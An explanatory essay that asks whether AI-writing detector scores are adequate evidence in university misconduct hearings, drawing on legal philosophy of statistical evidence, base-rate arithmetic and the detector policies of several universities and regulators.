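A student can dispute a plagiarism checker's match by opening the source it points to, but an AI detector has no such source to show. UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, reports that a student at a misconduct hearing was asked only one question, whether they could think of any reason why their writing might have come up as AI-generated. Only the detector's maker could really have answered that. The student was also told that the panel knew how unreliable the technology was, and the university dropped the allegation the following week.

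Students can still respond indirectly, for example by running their old essays through the same tool, but only if they know which tool the university used and what it reported. In another OIA case that Aformeziem describes, a university didn't show an international student the evidence before questioning them about the work. The ombudsman upheld the complaint in full.

### Is a score merely statistical evidence?

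Legal philosophers have long argued whether a high probability is enough to hold someone liable. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers sue one spectator and have no other evidence. He is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher, but most people think he should win. In a similar puzzle, an unidentified bus injures someone, and the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in town. Most people would not hold the company liable on that figure alone, but they would if a witness who is right 80% of the time said the bus was blue.

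If a survey found that 60% of a class had used a chatbot, penalising one of its members at random would be the gatecrasher case again. A detector score is different because it comes from the student's own essay. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that good evidence has a suitable causal connection with the fact in dispute. If a witness reports the bus's colour correctly, that colour caused the testimony, whereas the company's market share has no such connection with the accident. A correct detector result has this connection because the AI's wording caused the flag.

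David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), ask whether the evidence would have been different if the accused were innocent. The rodeo's figures would be practically the same if the spectator had bought a ticket. If a typical student had written the essay alone, a good detector would almost certainly not have flagged it. But if a tool flags most of what a particular student writes, it would probably have flagged the essay anyway. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher also connect this to incentives, since a penalty deters gatecrashing only if buying a ticket makes the penalty less likely. Similarly, writing honestly protects most students from a good detector but does little for a student whom the tool would flag regardless.

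Martin Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018) offers a stricter test, which is whether the evidence could be misleading without any need for an explanation. If the witness was wrong about the bus, there must be a reason, such as bad light or a lie, but if the spectator did pay, he is just one of the 499 and nothing needs explaining. A detector's mistakes sometimes have an explanation, such as a rigid genre, but a tool with a known error rate will flag some human essays in normal use, often for reasons nobody can identify. On this test, a bare score looks more like the rodeo figures than a witness's testimony, and so does a chance watermark match.

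Smith's test may be too strict, since an innocent person's DNA can also match by chance. In *R v Tsekiri* (2017), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that DNA on an object left at a crime scene can be enough on its own for a case to go to a jury. The odds against a chance match in such cases are around a billion to one, and no text detector comes close to that.

A score is therefore a trace of the particular text, but it is less specific than a fingerprint. It shows only that the text resembles AI writing, much as a shoe print in a common size fits many people. The chance that a flag is correct also depends on a purely statistical element, the base rate of AI use. With a 0.5% false-positive rate, a flagged essay has a 95% chance of being AI-written in a class where AI wrote a tenth of the essays, but 65% where it wrote one in a hundred. Two students could hand in the same essay,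 get the same score and receive different verdicts because of what their classmates did. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 99% or higher in both classes, and this unfairness nearly disappears.

The legal scholar David Kaye suggested in 1979 that the rodeo's organisers should lose because they offered only statistics when they might have found better evidence. His reasoning fits detector scores well, because a university that has only a score could nearly always have questioned the student.

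### What institutions now require

Turnitin says its score should not be the "sole basis for adverse actions against a student", the ABA Journal reports. Turnitin has an interest in not being blamed for its customers' decisions, but it also makes the sound argument that only people applying an institution's own rules can decide whether misconduct took place.

Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, has warned universities about detectors without banning them. Its *Gen AI strategies for Australian higher education* (2024) advises universities to guard against false positives and bias, and adds that detectors alone don't make assessment secure because people can alter AI text to get past them. *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (Lodge, Bearman and colleagues, 2025), which TEQSA commissioned, calls it "all but impossible" to detect AI use with certainty.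 Misconduct panels don't need certainty, so this doesn't settle whether a score alone is enough. The resource suggests, without prescribing, that universities allow AI within limits, set tasks in which it makes no difference, or supervise students directly.

Several universities have given up Turnitin's AI detector. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites unreliability, bias and cost, and reports that the tool rated human text as 100% AI more than once in the university's own tests. Curtin University's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) announced that it would switch the feature off on all campuses from 1 January 2026. The University of New England switched it off on 18 February for a reason that doesn't depend on the detector's accuracy: it now allows unrestricted AI use in ordinary learning tasks and holds its other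 assessments under controlled conditions. Oxford endorses no detector for academic decisions. Melbourne has kept Turnitin's detector but says it doesn't treat the result as definitive proof. Lakehead University's *Use of AI Detection Tools in Academic Integrity Investigations* (2025) tells instructors to use detectors only to supplement more reliable evidence, if at all.

Aformeziem accepts that checking work without detectors, through oral examinations and staged submissions, takes more staff time per student, and that universities turned to detection software partly because it was cheaper.

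Rules also differ in who has to prove what:

| Institution | What the accuser must do | What the student must do |
|---|---|---|
| OIA (England and Wales) | Prove misconduct, share any detector report and weigh it against other evidence | Nothing, though the university may ask for notes and drafts |
| University of Sydney | Prove misconduct with more than a score or a marker's instinct | Nothing, and neither silence nor missing drafts count as guilt |
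| University at Buffalo | Show unauthorised AI use with evidence beyond the score | Not stated |
| Australian Catholic University, 2024 | Have evidence beyond Turnitin's score, by its own account | Supply notes and search histories when staff asked |
| Brewton-Parker Christian University | Not stated | Prove that the work is original |

The OIA entry comes from the OIA's *Casework note*, and RNZ (2025) quotes the Australian Catholic University's claim that it immediately dismissed any case where the score was the only evidence. Under the Brewton-Parker rule, which Bassett and colleagues quote, a score could be enough in practice if a student can't prove originality, whatever the university's policy on detectors. Something similar happened to Orion Newby at Adelphi, where his professor thought the system treated students as responsible by default.

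Putting the burden of proof on the university helps only if the panel engages with the student's evidence. In one of the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* cases, a postgraduate's essay had a high detector score and some non-existent references. The student supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay, but the university upheld the allegation without explaining why it found this evidence unpersuasive. After the OIA raised concerns, the university offered to reconsider the case from the beginning.

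A ban on using a score as the "sole" evidence is also easy to satisfy, because a panel can add a second detector's result or a list of suspicious phrases. Both may largely repeat what the first score showed. The rule works better if the extra evidence must come from something other than the text's style, such as a conversation with the author about the work or a citation to a source that doesn't exist.

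A score alone can more reasonably justify a conversation than a penalty. Geneva College investigates any paper that Turnitin scores at 25% or more, a policy that Bassett and colleagues criticise for relying on the score in isolation. An investigation is much less serious than a finding of guilt, but an article on a Newcastle University blog argues that a flag can bias the rest of the process, because investigators who know about it interpret the evidence accordingly. A university could reduce that risk by also questioning some unflagged students and not telling the examiner which students the detector had flagged.
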